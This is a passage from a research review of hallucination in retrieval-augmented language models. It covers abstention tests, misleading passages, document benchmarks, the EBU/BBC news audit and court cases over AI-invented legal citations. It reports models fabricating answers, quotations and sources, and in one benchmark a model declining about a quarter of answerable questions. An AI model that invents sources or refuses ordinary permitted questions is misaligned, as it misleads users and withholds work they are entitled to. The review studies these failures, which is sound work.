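| General, answerable half | Correct answers | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| General, unanswerable half | Correct abstentions | 54.7% | 47.7% |

Search improved the answers in both studies, most of all for obscure facts about a game. Its effect on abstention went in opposite directions.

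The fall in correct abstentions in the study by Xie and colleagues comes largely from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. Across the other eight models, the average fell from 52.7% to 50.2%, while correct answers rose by about 13 points. The paper's text reports average changes for all nine models of 24.0% for correct answers and 12.8% for abstentions, but these are relative changes, equal to 13.3 and 7.0 points. The models had the most trouble recognizing a question as unanswerable when it left out a detail that no document could supply, such as which Georgia the user meant. With search on, the nine models abstained on 22.0% of these questions, down from 27.7%, compared with about 60% for each of the other two kinds.

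The rise on Minecraft is much larger and more consistent. It was statistically significant in 38 of 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting, and none showed a significant fall. One reason may be that models could see that the answer was missing from the passages. When asked how many armor points copper horse armor provides, Gemma 4 31B replied that its text listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond versions. Without passages, Llama 3.3 70B invented a figure of 8, but the correct figure is 4. Xie and colleagues also found that models abstained more when the search results included text indicating that the question had no answer. Models that rarely admit ignorance without search, as on Minecraft, also have more room to improve than models that already abstain half the time. The Minecraft prompt probably encouraged abstention too, because it asked for a particular sentence when the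 model could not answer.

Thakur and colleagues separated correct abstentions from replies that denied the premise of the question, such as Qwen3 32B's reply that copper horse armor "is not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore provide 0 points. Such denials made up 32.4% of replies to unanswerable questions without retrieval and 13.8% with it. That leaves outright answers at about half of the replies without retrieval and 30% with it, so fabrication fell but remained common.

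Qwen3 Next had one of the lower fabrication rates in Roig's tests with long documents, but here it reported that information was missing in only 13% of cases, partly because it often responded that the item did not exist. A model's ranking on one test of abstention may therefore be a poor predictor of its ranking on another. Newer and larger models were not reliably better at reporting that they lacked the information, though larger ones answered more of the answerable questions correctly.

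Retrieval can also make a model too cautious. *MuninAI* (2026), a report on software for research groups, compared three models with and without five retrieved abstracts, and all three did worse with them. According to the report, when the search missed the right document, the two Qwen models treated the abstracts as authoritative and declined questions they might have answered from memory. The third model, gpt-oss-20b, ended its turn without a final answer on 162 of 199 questions, which looks more like a fault in the setup than an effect of the abstracts.

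### More passages and closer matches

Retrieving more passages makes it more likely that one of them contains the answer, but it also adds distractors. Thakur and colleagues ran eight models with one to ten passages. The table shows averages across the eight models.

| Passages | Correct answers, answerable questions | Correct abstentions, unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.7% | 58.5% |
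| 2 | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| 3 | 68.2% | 54.8% |
| 5 | 70.4% | 52.4% |
| 10 | 72.2% | 49.9% |

The second passage added about 10 points of accuracy, but going from five passages to ten added less than 2 and reduced abstention by 2.5 points. If a correct answer and a correct abstention are worth the same, ten passages are better than five unless more than about two in five questions lack an answer. If an invented answer does real harm, that threshold is much lower.

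Joren and colleagues found a similar plateau in the share of questions for which the retrieved text contained enough information to answer. Raising the limit on retrieved text from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens increased this share modestly, and raising it to 10,000 had almost no further effect.

Better search software made abstention slightly worse. Twelve models correctly abstained on 59.4% of the unanswerable questions when the software matched only keywords, 54.7% when it also compared embeddings, and 49.8% when it added rewording and reranking. Accuracy on the answerable questions was 65.7% with keywords alone, 70.1% with embeddings, and 71.4% with rewording and reranking added. Few of these differences are statistically significant for any single model. A plausible explanation is that better software finds more convincing substitutes when the answer does not exist.

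Extra detail in the question had a similar effect. Each Minecraft question came with a short scenario, such as a player riding across the plains and charging a leap over a fence gate. Removing the scenario raised correct abstentions from 50.9% to 57.4%, and all ten models improved. The scenario had caused the search to retrieve passages about familiar parts of the game that did not contain the missing fact. The model also read the scenario in its prompt, so the experiment cannot separate the scenario's effect on the search from its effect on the model.

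### Passages that are false

In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) edited correct passages to support a wrong answer, whereas none of the Minecraft passages were deliberately false. Setiawan placed each edited passage among other search results and explicitly instructed three small models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, to abstain when they could not answer.

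The models abstained reliably when the evidence was missing. When it was misleading, they answered 41.6% of the questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. The models therefore repeated the error on about 26% of all questions with misleading evidence. Setiawan points out that the instruction is to check whether the context is sufficient, not whether it is correct. A convincing false passage counts as sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition.

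A model needs another source to catch the error, either a second passage or its own parametric knowledge. Setiawan tested a check for conflicts between sources, which cut the share of misleading questions that the model answered from 41.6% to 13.3% but also discarded many correct answers. A separate program that checked whether the text supported the answer kept more of the correct ones. It failed when the model's parametric knowledge and the false passage contained the same wrong answer.

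Relying on a model's training over a retrieved passage can protect against false documents, but it can also block updated facts. People use retrieval because the information from training may be incomplete or outdated. If most warranties in the training text covered compressors for five years, a model that discounted surprising passages would reject the correct seven-year term.

Conflicts between two passages are easier to spot because both are in the prompt. Even so, many models in *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) relied on one source without checking it against the others. Claude Sonnet 4 noticed every contradiction and abstained, but it also declined 25.9% of the questions it should have answered, compared with 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) describes a benchmark with five levels of evidence, on which models also answered too often when the evidence conflicted.

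*Shadows in the Attention* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) appears to show that models hallucinate more as flawed passages are added to a prompt. The researchers started with questions about common misconceptions and added snippets written by GPT-4o over 15 rounds, which gave 16 versions of each prompt, including the one with no snippets. One series mixed mostly true statements with a few subtle errors, and the other used misleading or distracting material. The paper reports that hallucinations in six small models rose steadily, then leveled off after five to seven rounds.

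The published figures do not show a steady rise. For Qwen2.5-7B with the mostly true snippets, the rate was 86% after one round, 94% after five, 90% after eleven and 92% after fifteen. Every rate is a multiple of 2%, which suggests a sample of 50 questions, so a change of 4 points would be two answers. The table also omits the round without snippets, which is needed to tell whether adding any did harm.

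A bigger problem is that the software may not have measured the models' own answers. From the seventh round on, all six models have exactly the same average similarity to the reference answers, 0.8228 in one series and 0.8119 in the other. Two of the models even share entire rows of results. Six different models are unlikely to get identical averages from their own answers. The scoring program may have treated the snippets as part of each answer and cut the text off at a fixed length, so that it scored the same snippets every time. Setiawan's experiment is much better evidence that false passages cause false answers.

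### Deciding when to answer

Since models answer some questions correctly without sufficient context and others incorrectly with it, Joren and colleagues combine the label with the model's own confidence. They ask the model how likely its answer is to be right, or have it judge a set of its own sampled answers. A second, smaller model labels the context. A logistic regression, which is a simple statistical formula fitted to past results, then estimates the probability $h$ that the answer is wrong:

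$$h = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - bc - ds)}}$$

Here $c$ is the model's confidence, $s$ is 1 if the context is sufficient and 0 if not, and $a$, $b$ and $d$ are the fitted weights. The system abstains when $h$ exceeds a chosen limit.

Suppose the weights are 2, 4 and 1, and the risk limit is 30%. At a confidence of 0.6, the estimated risk is 20% with sufficient context and 40% without it, so the system answers only when the context is sufficient. At a confidence of 0.8, the estimated risk without sufficient context is 23%, so the system answers even without it. Lowering the limit reduces coverage because the system then answers only at lower estimated risk.

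Adding the label raised the share of attempted answers that were correct by 2% to 10%, compared with using confidence alone at the same coverage. The gain was largest for Gemma on HotpotQA, a set of questions that often require linking facts. On Musique, a harder set of this kind, Gemma got only 18.4% right overall and the fitted weight for the label was zero, so the label made no difference. The method also needs past questions with known answers, at least to fit the weights.

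Fine-tuning the model worked less well. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 examples, and in some versions they replaced a fifth of the answers with "I don't know". The table shows the results on Musique with passages in the prompt.

| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| Right answers only | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% |
| "I don't know" for a random fifth | 23.0% | 1.2% | 75.8% |
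| "I don't know" for a fifth, all with insufficient context | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% |

Training on right answers eliminated abstention, and the "I don't know" examples restored only a little of it. This may be partly because the researchers tested the saved version of each model that gave the most correct answers. That criterion gives no credit for abstaining, so it favors models that guess. Kalai and colleagues blame the same incentive for hallucination in general.

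Other training can do more, but the model may then leave many answerable questions unanswered. Thakur and colleagues tested Trust-Align 3B, a small model trained to answer only from retrieved documents. It abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable Minecraft questions, up from 35.7% for the model it was built from, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

A system can also respond to insufficient context by searching again. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product that does this. One component compares the question with the retrieved passages and a draft answer, lists what is missing and triggers a search for it. For example, if a doctor asks about a patient's medications, diet and allergies and the first search finds nothing on allergies, the next might look for "rashes". In a test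 of 824 questions that each required linking several facts, the system had to choose among four collections and answered 90.1% correctly. Google reports gains of up to 34% over standard RAG on factuality datasets, though it was testing its own product.

On Minecraft, letting models request up to two more searches raised accuracy on answerable questions only from 68.5% to 69.3%, while correct abstentions fell from 56.4% to 46.4%. For example, GPT-OSS 120B first responded that it had no information on an item called the Sulfur Cube, but after further searching it found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. This is compatible with Google's result, because searching again helps when the collection contains the missing fact, as Google's did. When the fact is missing from the collection, more searches give the model more chances to find a passage about something else and answer from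 it.

### What a perfect search would leave

*VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much recent models could still gain from better search. It used 1,452 questions about real PDFs, including financial reports, research papers and manuals. People had marked the pages that contained each answer, so the researchers could give the models exactly those pages. The table shows accuracy for four of the nine models.

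| Model | No document | Three retrieved pages | All pages | Only the right pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2% | 59.4% | 56.0% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.0% | 71.3% | 72.0% | 76.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.9% | 72.5% | 75.4% | 80.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4% | 74.9% | 79.1% | 81.7% |

For Claude Opus 5.5, retrieval added 53.5 points, mostly by supplying facts that could not have been in its training data. A perfect search would add another 6.8 points. The model lost the remaining 18.3 points even with the right pages in the prompt.

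When the search missed one of the right pages, the accuracy of GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models fell 35 to 39 points below their score with perfect pages. When it found them all, the gap was only 2 to 4 points, so one or two irrelevant pages had little effect on these models. Gemini 2.5 Pro still lost 19.9 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9. In 87% of these errors, the model cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it, so a citation does not prove that an answer is right. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) likewise found retrieved evidence attached to nearly all the wrong answers that two commercial tools gave to ordinary questions.

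Reading all the pages worked better than retrieval for the newest models, by 4.3 points for Claude Opus 5.5. The advantage shrank for documents longer than 100 pages. The system read documents longer than eight pages in batches and combined the findings, so these results do not show how the models handle a whole report in a single prompt. With GPT-5.4, reading all the pages cost about ten times as much as retrieval.

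The models did worst on tables. On tables from financial reports, the nine models averaged 28.9% even when given exactly the right pages. The models received these pages as images, and adding a typed copy of the table raised GPT-5.4's score on these questions from 27.7% to 68.5%, so most of the difficulty was in reading the page. Someone who needs figures from an annual report may gain more from giving the model a clean spreadsheet than from using a better search tool.

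Sourati and colleagues graded the answers against the documents, so a model that accurately copied an outdated figure would get full marks. Whoever maintains the collection would have to prevent such errors, for example by removing the freezer's 2021 warranty or marking it as expired.

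## Evidence from large question sets and from tools in use

In the retrieval experiments, researchers chose the documents and could run the same question with search on or off. A lawyer or a news reader usually asks once, through a product whose search software and hidden instructions outsiders cannot inspect. Evidence about this kind of use is observational and comes from statistical studies of large question sets, product audits, and court records. It covers conditions that the experiments leave out, but the wording, the task and the tool often change together, so a difference in errors could come from any of them.

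### A risk label for 369,837 questions

In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) at the bank JPMorgan looked for features of a question's wording that are associated with hallucination. They had GPT-4o label 369,837 questions for 17 features, such as negation, rare words and lack of specificity. GPT-4o also paraphrased each question six times and answered every paraphrase. The team classed a question as Safe if none of the six answers was a hallucination, Borderline if one to three were, and Risky if four or more were.

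Each answer's score combined the yes-or-no verdict of a language model acting as judge, weighted 0.6, with two measures of shared wording, weighted 0.3 and 0.1. The threshold was 0.5, so the judge's verdict alone determines whether an answer passes, because a yes adds 0.6 and the other two measures together add at most 0.4.

Three ordered classes call for an ordinal model, which works with odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The model has two boundaries, one between Safe and Borderline and one between Borderline and Risky. For boundary $k$,

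$$\frac{P(\text{above } k)}{P(\text{below } k)} = e^{\,b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots - \tau_k}$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if the question has feature $i$ and 0 if not, $b_i$ is the weight the model fits to that feature, and $\tau_k$ sets the position of the boundary. A feature multiplies the odds by $e^{b_i}$, its odds ratio, and the model assumes that the ratio is the same at both boundaries.

Lack of specificity has a weight of 0.868, so its odds ratio is about 2.38. Suppose a question has a 30% chance of being Risky, which is odds of 0.43. Multiplying by 2.38 gives odds of 1.02, or a 51% chance, so the question is about 1.7 times as likely to be Risky, not 2.38 times. Answerability, with an odds ratio of 0.33, would lower the same 30% to 12%.

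| Feature | Meaning | Odds ratio | Questions with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of specificity | Several readings fit, as in "Tell me about Tesla" | 2.38 | 65,839 |
| Clause complexity | Several subordinate clauses | 1.76 | 60,771 |
| Excessive details | Asides that don't affect the answer | 1.28 | 7,141 |
| Contextual constraints | A time, place or condition that narrows the answer | 1.05 | 242,475 |
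| Answerability | A checkable answer exists in the context or in common knowledge | 0.33 | 343,340 |

The "excessive details" label covers only irrelevant detail, such as a notebook from a trip to Italy in a request to define mitosis, so the result for it is not evidence against detailed prompts in general. Only about 2% of the questions had such detail, and Watson and colleagues found too few comparable questions without it to estimate an adjusted effect.

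They compared unspecific questions with specific ones that were similar in their other features, dataset and type of task. The unspecific questions were an estimated 20 to 21 percentage points more likely to be Risky. This agrees in direction with the paired test by Sadi and colleagues, in which deleting a question's subject made the models' guesses less accurate.

The paper recommends adding a time, a place or the name of an entity. Its own estimates support this only weakly, because neither constraints nor named entities made a measurable difference in the same adjusted comparison. This may be because the labels record whether a question has a constraint, not whether it has the one it needs. For example, "When was the bridge in Scotland completed?" names a place but could refer to many bridges.

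### What the labels may be measuring

The questions that Watson and colleagues call "real-world queries" come from 13 question-answering datasets, with about three quarters from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and the Wikipedia-based SQuAD. Few resemble everyday messages to a chatbot, such as one about a broken freezer. If a question was vague, an answer that was true under a different reading could be marked wrong, as in the test by Sadi and colleagues.

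The study tested only GPT-4o, which also labeled the features. Using the same model for both matters most for answerability. The instructions defined a question as answerable if it had a verifiable answer in the supplied context or in widely known facts. GPT-4o is probably more likely to label a question answerable when it can answer it correctly, in which case the label partly measures the model's own knowledge. Watson and colleagues report only an association for answerability, because the few questions that lacked it differed too much from the rest for a fair comparison.

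The published odds ratios come from a statistical model that does not adjust for dataset or task. In a second version that does, the main features' associations with errors keep the same direction, as they do when the researchers leave out any one dataset. So no single dataset explains the link between vague questions and errors, but all the estimates come from testing the same language model on the same kind of question.

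### Why longer questions look both safer and riskier

Across all the questions, risk fell as length increased. But when Watson and colleagues split the questions by task, risk rose with length for open questions, stayed low and roughly flat for questions with a passage to answer from, and was in between for multiple-choice questions.

These results are compatible because risk differs so much between tasks. Based on GPT-4o's answers, 44.5% of the open questions were Risky, compared with 23.1% of the multiple-choice questions and 8.0% of those with a passage. The paper measures the length of the question plus any context, so questions with a passage are long, and they are also usually safe. Suppose 40% of 10-token open questions are Risky, along with 50% of 30-token open questions and 8% of 200-token questions with a passage. Risk then rises with length among the open questions, even though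 the longest prompts overall are the safest.

In the combined data, length therefore partly reflects whether the model was given something to read. Among open questions, longer ones may be harder, since a question that links several facts takes more words. Neither pattern shows what effect lengthening a particular question would have. The study also did not try to fill a context window, so it provides no evidence for or against the claim that fabrication rises near the limit.

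### Legal research tools

Legal research companies sell tools that search case law before answering, and some advertised them as a solution to hallucination. The preprint of *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) quotes LexisNexis promising "hallucination-free" legal citations and Casetext describing retrieval as "eliminating" hallucination.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in the law journal version of *Hallucination-Free?*, tested such claims with more than 200 open-ended legal questions, which they wrote and registered in advance so they could not pick questions after seeing the answers. According to the team's summary, Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI gave incorrect information more than 17% of the time, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated more than 34% of the time. All three made fewer errors than general-purpose GPT-4. These results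 fit the experiments in which retrieval improved answers without making them reliable.

With about 200 questions, chance alone could move the 17% rate by around 5 percentage points and the 34% rate by around 7, so the gap between the products is probably real. The rates are harder to apply to daily work because the team wrote the questions to probe the tools. A lawyer who mostly asks for well-known statutes might see fewer errors.

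infoDOCKET's *New Findings AI on Trial* (2024) quotes the team's explanation that an answer can fail in two ways. It can misstate the law or a fact, or it can be "misgrounded", meaning that it states the law correctly but cites a source that does not support it. A misgrounded answer is true, so a test that checked only the statement of law would pass it. A lawyer who repeated the citation in court would still be in trouble.

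LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution about the audit because the researchers appear to have tested earlier versions of the products. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on the current versions, so the 17% and 34% figures are best read as evidence that retrieval did not eliminate errors in 2024.

### AI assistants and the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a larger audit of consumer products by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from audience searches, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorializing and the separation of opinion from fact.

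Overall, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), followed by inaccuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). The 45% is not a hallucination rate, since an accurate answer with no link to a source could count toward it.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
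| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |

All four assistants had significant accuracy issues in 18% to 22% of answers. Gemini's results look much worse because of how it presented its sources, and the wording of the test may have contributed. Each question began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible." Gemini often responded by attributing its claims to the named broadcaster without a supporting link. In one answer, it said its main points came from NPR and then listed 11 sources, none of them from NPR. Evaluators noted false or uncheckable attributions of this kind in 54% of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's.

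The EBU and BBC suspect that the instruction triggered the behavior but cannot be sure, because they did not run the questions without it. If they are right, a more specific prompt led to more unsupported claims in one product but had little of that effect in the other three.

Some accuracy errors involved outdated information, as in the example of the freezer owner's warranty. Asked in late May 2025 who the pope was, Copilot named Francis and added that he had died on April 21. In an answer about bird flu, it said a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. Copilot had the information that should have ruled out each claim, in the date of death it gave and the date of the article it cited.

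The rate of significant issues varied about as much by question as by product. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had significant issues, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A different set of questions could therefore have changed the overall figure substantially. The raters also worked for organizations with a stake in the result, since assistants compete with broadcasters for readers.

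The BBC had run a smaller test six months earlier. The share of answers in its samples with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. The share with accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance with samples of 362 and 237 answers. The BBC also switched from paid to free versions of some products, so the comparison may understate the assistants' improvement.

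Refusals fell as well, from 3% in that first round to 0.5% across the 3,113 questions of the international study. The EBU and BBC also cite a count by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. In that count, chatbots left 31% of prompts unanswered in August 2024 and none a year later, after they began to search the web. The count cannot show that search caused the change, because developers also replaced the models during that year. The retrieval experiments gave conflicting results on whether search makes models abstain less.

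The EBU does not seem to have repeated the study in 2026. In July, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 45% figure. The nearest thing to a newer audit is a test described in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). NPR and NewsGuard gave six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods. Every chatbot caught the false premise in a question about why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled.

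*AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The chatbots' result is encouraging, but rejecting a well-known falsehood is a different task from answering an ordinary question about a fast-moving story, so the two audits cannot show a trend.

### Invented sources and real ones that do not fit

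In the EBU and BBC report, Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT each produced plausible links to pages that did not exist, some of them on the broadcasters' own sites. All four assistants also made a more basic error, citing real pages that did not contain the claim. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called these references "ceremonial citations".

Quotations had both kinds of error too. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them. In an answer about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, Perplexity quoted a union leader as saying a sentence she had not said, although the cited article contained a similar one. The same answer attributed a statement to a city council spokesperson that the BBC could not find anywhere.

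Only the spokesperson's statement is a fabrication. A program can easily detect an invented link by trying to open it, and an altered quotation by searching the cited page for the exact words. Checking automatically whether a real page supports a paraphrased claim is much harder. People rarely check this by hand either, since journalists in the study sometimes needed several hours to check one answer.

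### What courts have found

Court rulings describe individual failures in more detail than the audits do. The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023. Charlotin's public database of such rulings, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists ten fabricated cases in *Mata* and ChatGPT as the tool used.

The errors in the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), an appeal over a criminal sentence, came from a retrieval-based legal tool. The defense lawyer had a staff member upload documents from the lower court to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI platform, to create a first draft. He then worked on the draft for six hours. The judges became suspicious partly because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

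The authorities the judges questioned were all real, but three quotations appeared in none of them, and the judges found nothing similar in any other relevant source. The brief also claimed that an earlier decision, *Washington*, had reversed a longer sentence of the kind at issue, but the court had upheld it. The lawyer admitted that AI had produced the false quotations and that he had not checked the draft properly. The court denied him payment for the appeal, replaced him and referred the matter for possible discipline. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites the case as an example of how legal systems with retrieval still hallucinate.

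In *Lacey v. State Farm* (C.D. Cal. 2025), an insurance dispute, lawyers from two firms filed a ten-page brief based on an AI-generated outline. About nine of its 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the authorities did not exist. When Michael Wilner, the retired judge overseeing the dispute, asked about those two, the lawyers removed them and refiled the brief with about half a dozen AI errors still in it. Wilner ordered the firms to pay $31,100. He wrote that the brief had persuaded or at least intrigued him until he looked up the decisions, and that he had nearly put the false material in an order.

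LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) describes several kinds of false citation in another case, *Whiting v. City of Athens*. Together, *Whiting* and *Farris* show how much the effort of checking citations varies.

| What was wrong | Example | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | *Berg v. Knox Cnty.*, in *Whiting* | Search for its name |
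| The citation leads to unrelated cases | *Jones v. Hamilton Cnty.*, in *Whiting* | Look up the volume and page |
| The quotation does not exist | Three quotations in *Farris* | Search the text of the real source |
| The decision does not support the claim | *Washington*, in *Farris* | Read the decision |

This difference in effort probably skews the public record. Among the 50 most recent entries in Charlotin's database in early May 2026, 42 involved at least one invented authority or document, while six involved only false quotations or misrepresented sources. Lawyers may actually submit invented cases more often, but an opponent or a clerk can also spot them within minutes. In the news audit, journalists checked every answer and found widespread problems with real sources.

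### Why 2,184 cases give no error rate

Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that Charlotin's database listed about 712 cases at the end of 2025. The database listed 1,398 in early May 2026 and 2,184 on October 10, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to the vendor Vaquill's October count. It grew by about five cases a day in 2026, both before and after early May.

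The count cannot be converted into an error rate, because it includes only some invented citations and nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. Charlotin includes a case only if a court or tribunal discussed the use of AI more than in passing and, with a few exceptions, found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. An invented citation is therefore counted only if it gets past the lawyer's own checks, reaches a court, is noticed and leads to a decision that Charlotin learns of.

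Very different error rates can produce the same number of cases in the database. Suppose people file 200,000 documents written with AI and 5% contain a fabrication. That makes 10,000 faulty filings, and if 22% of them end up in the database, it lists 2,200 cases. At the same 22%, it would also list 2,200 cases if people filed 10 million such documents and only 0.1% contained a fabrication, which is one-fiftieth of the first error rate.

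Growth in the count is just as ambiguous. The count could keep rising even as the tools improve, because more people use AI, judges have learned to look for fake citations, or readers send Charlotin more cases.

The database is also a poor basis for comparing tools. Only four of the same 50 entries from the spring name a product. Three name legal research tools from LexisNexis or Westlaw, and one gives "Claude or ChatGPT". That three-in-four share is an unreliable measure of how often legal tools are responsible, because a lawyer explaining a fake citation to a judge has more reason to mention a respected legal product than a free chatbot. In addition, 28 of the 50 cases involved people without a lawyer, who may have no access to such products.

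### Prompt, user, task and tool

It is hard to assign blame even in a well-documented case like *Lacey*. The lawyer who prepared the outline declared that he had used CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini, ABA Journal reports, but the order does not trace the false citations to any one of them. The outcome also depended on the users, because the tools might have done no harm if someone at either firm had checked the outline.

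In *Farris* the tool is known, but the opinion does not include the staff member's instructions or the passages that CoCounsel retrieved. The search may have missed the right decisions, or it may have found them and given the model sufficient context, which the model then misused, as models often did in the experiments on retrieved documents. A vague request could also have contributed. The uploaded court documents may have made the prompt very long, but neither the opinion nor the audits of legal and news tools report prompt length, so none of this evidence can test whether fabrication rises near the limit of the context window.

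The news audit separates more of these factors because it gave all four assistants the same questions with the same kind of instruction. The gap between Gemini and the others therefore reflects differences between the products. But each product combines a model, a search system and hidden instructions, and the audit compared only the finished answers. To separate the effects of those parts, a company would have to save the prompt, the retrieved pages and the answer, then rerun the request with one part changed.
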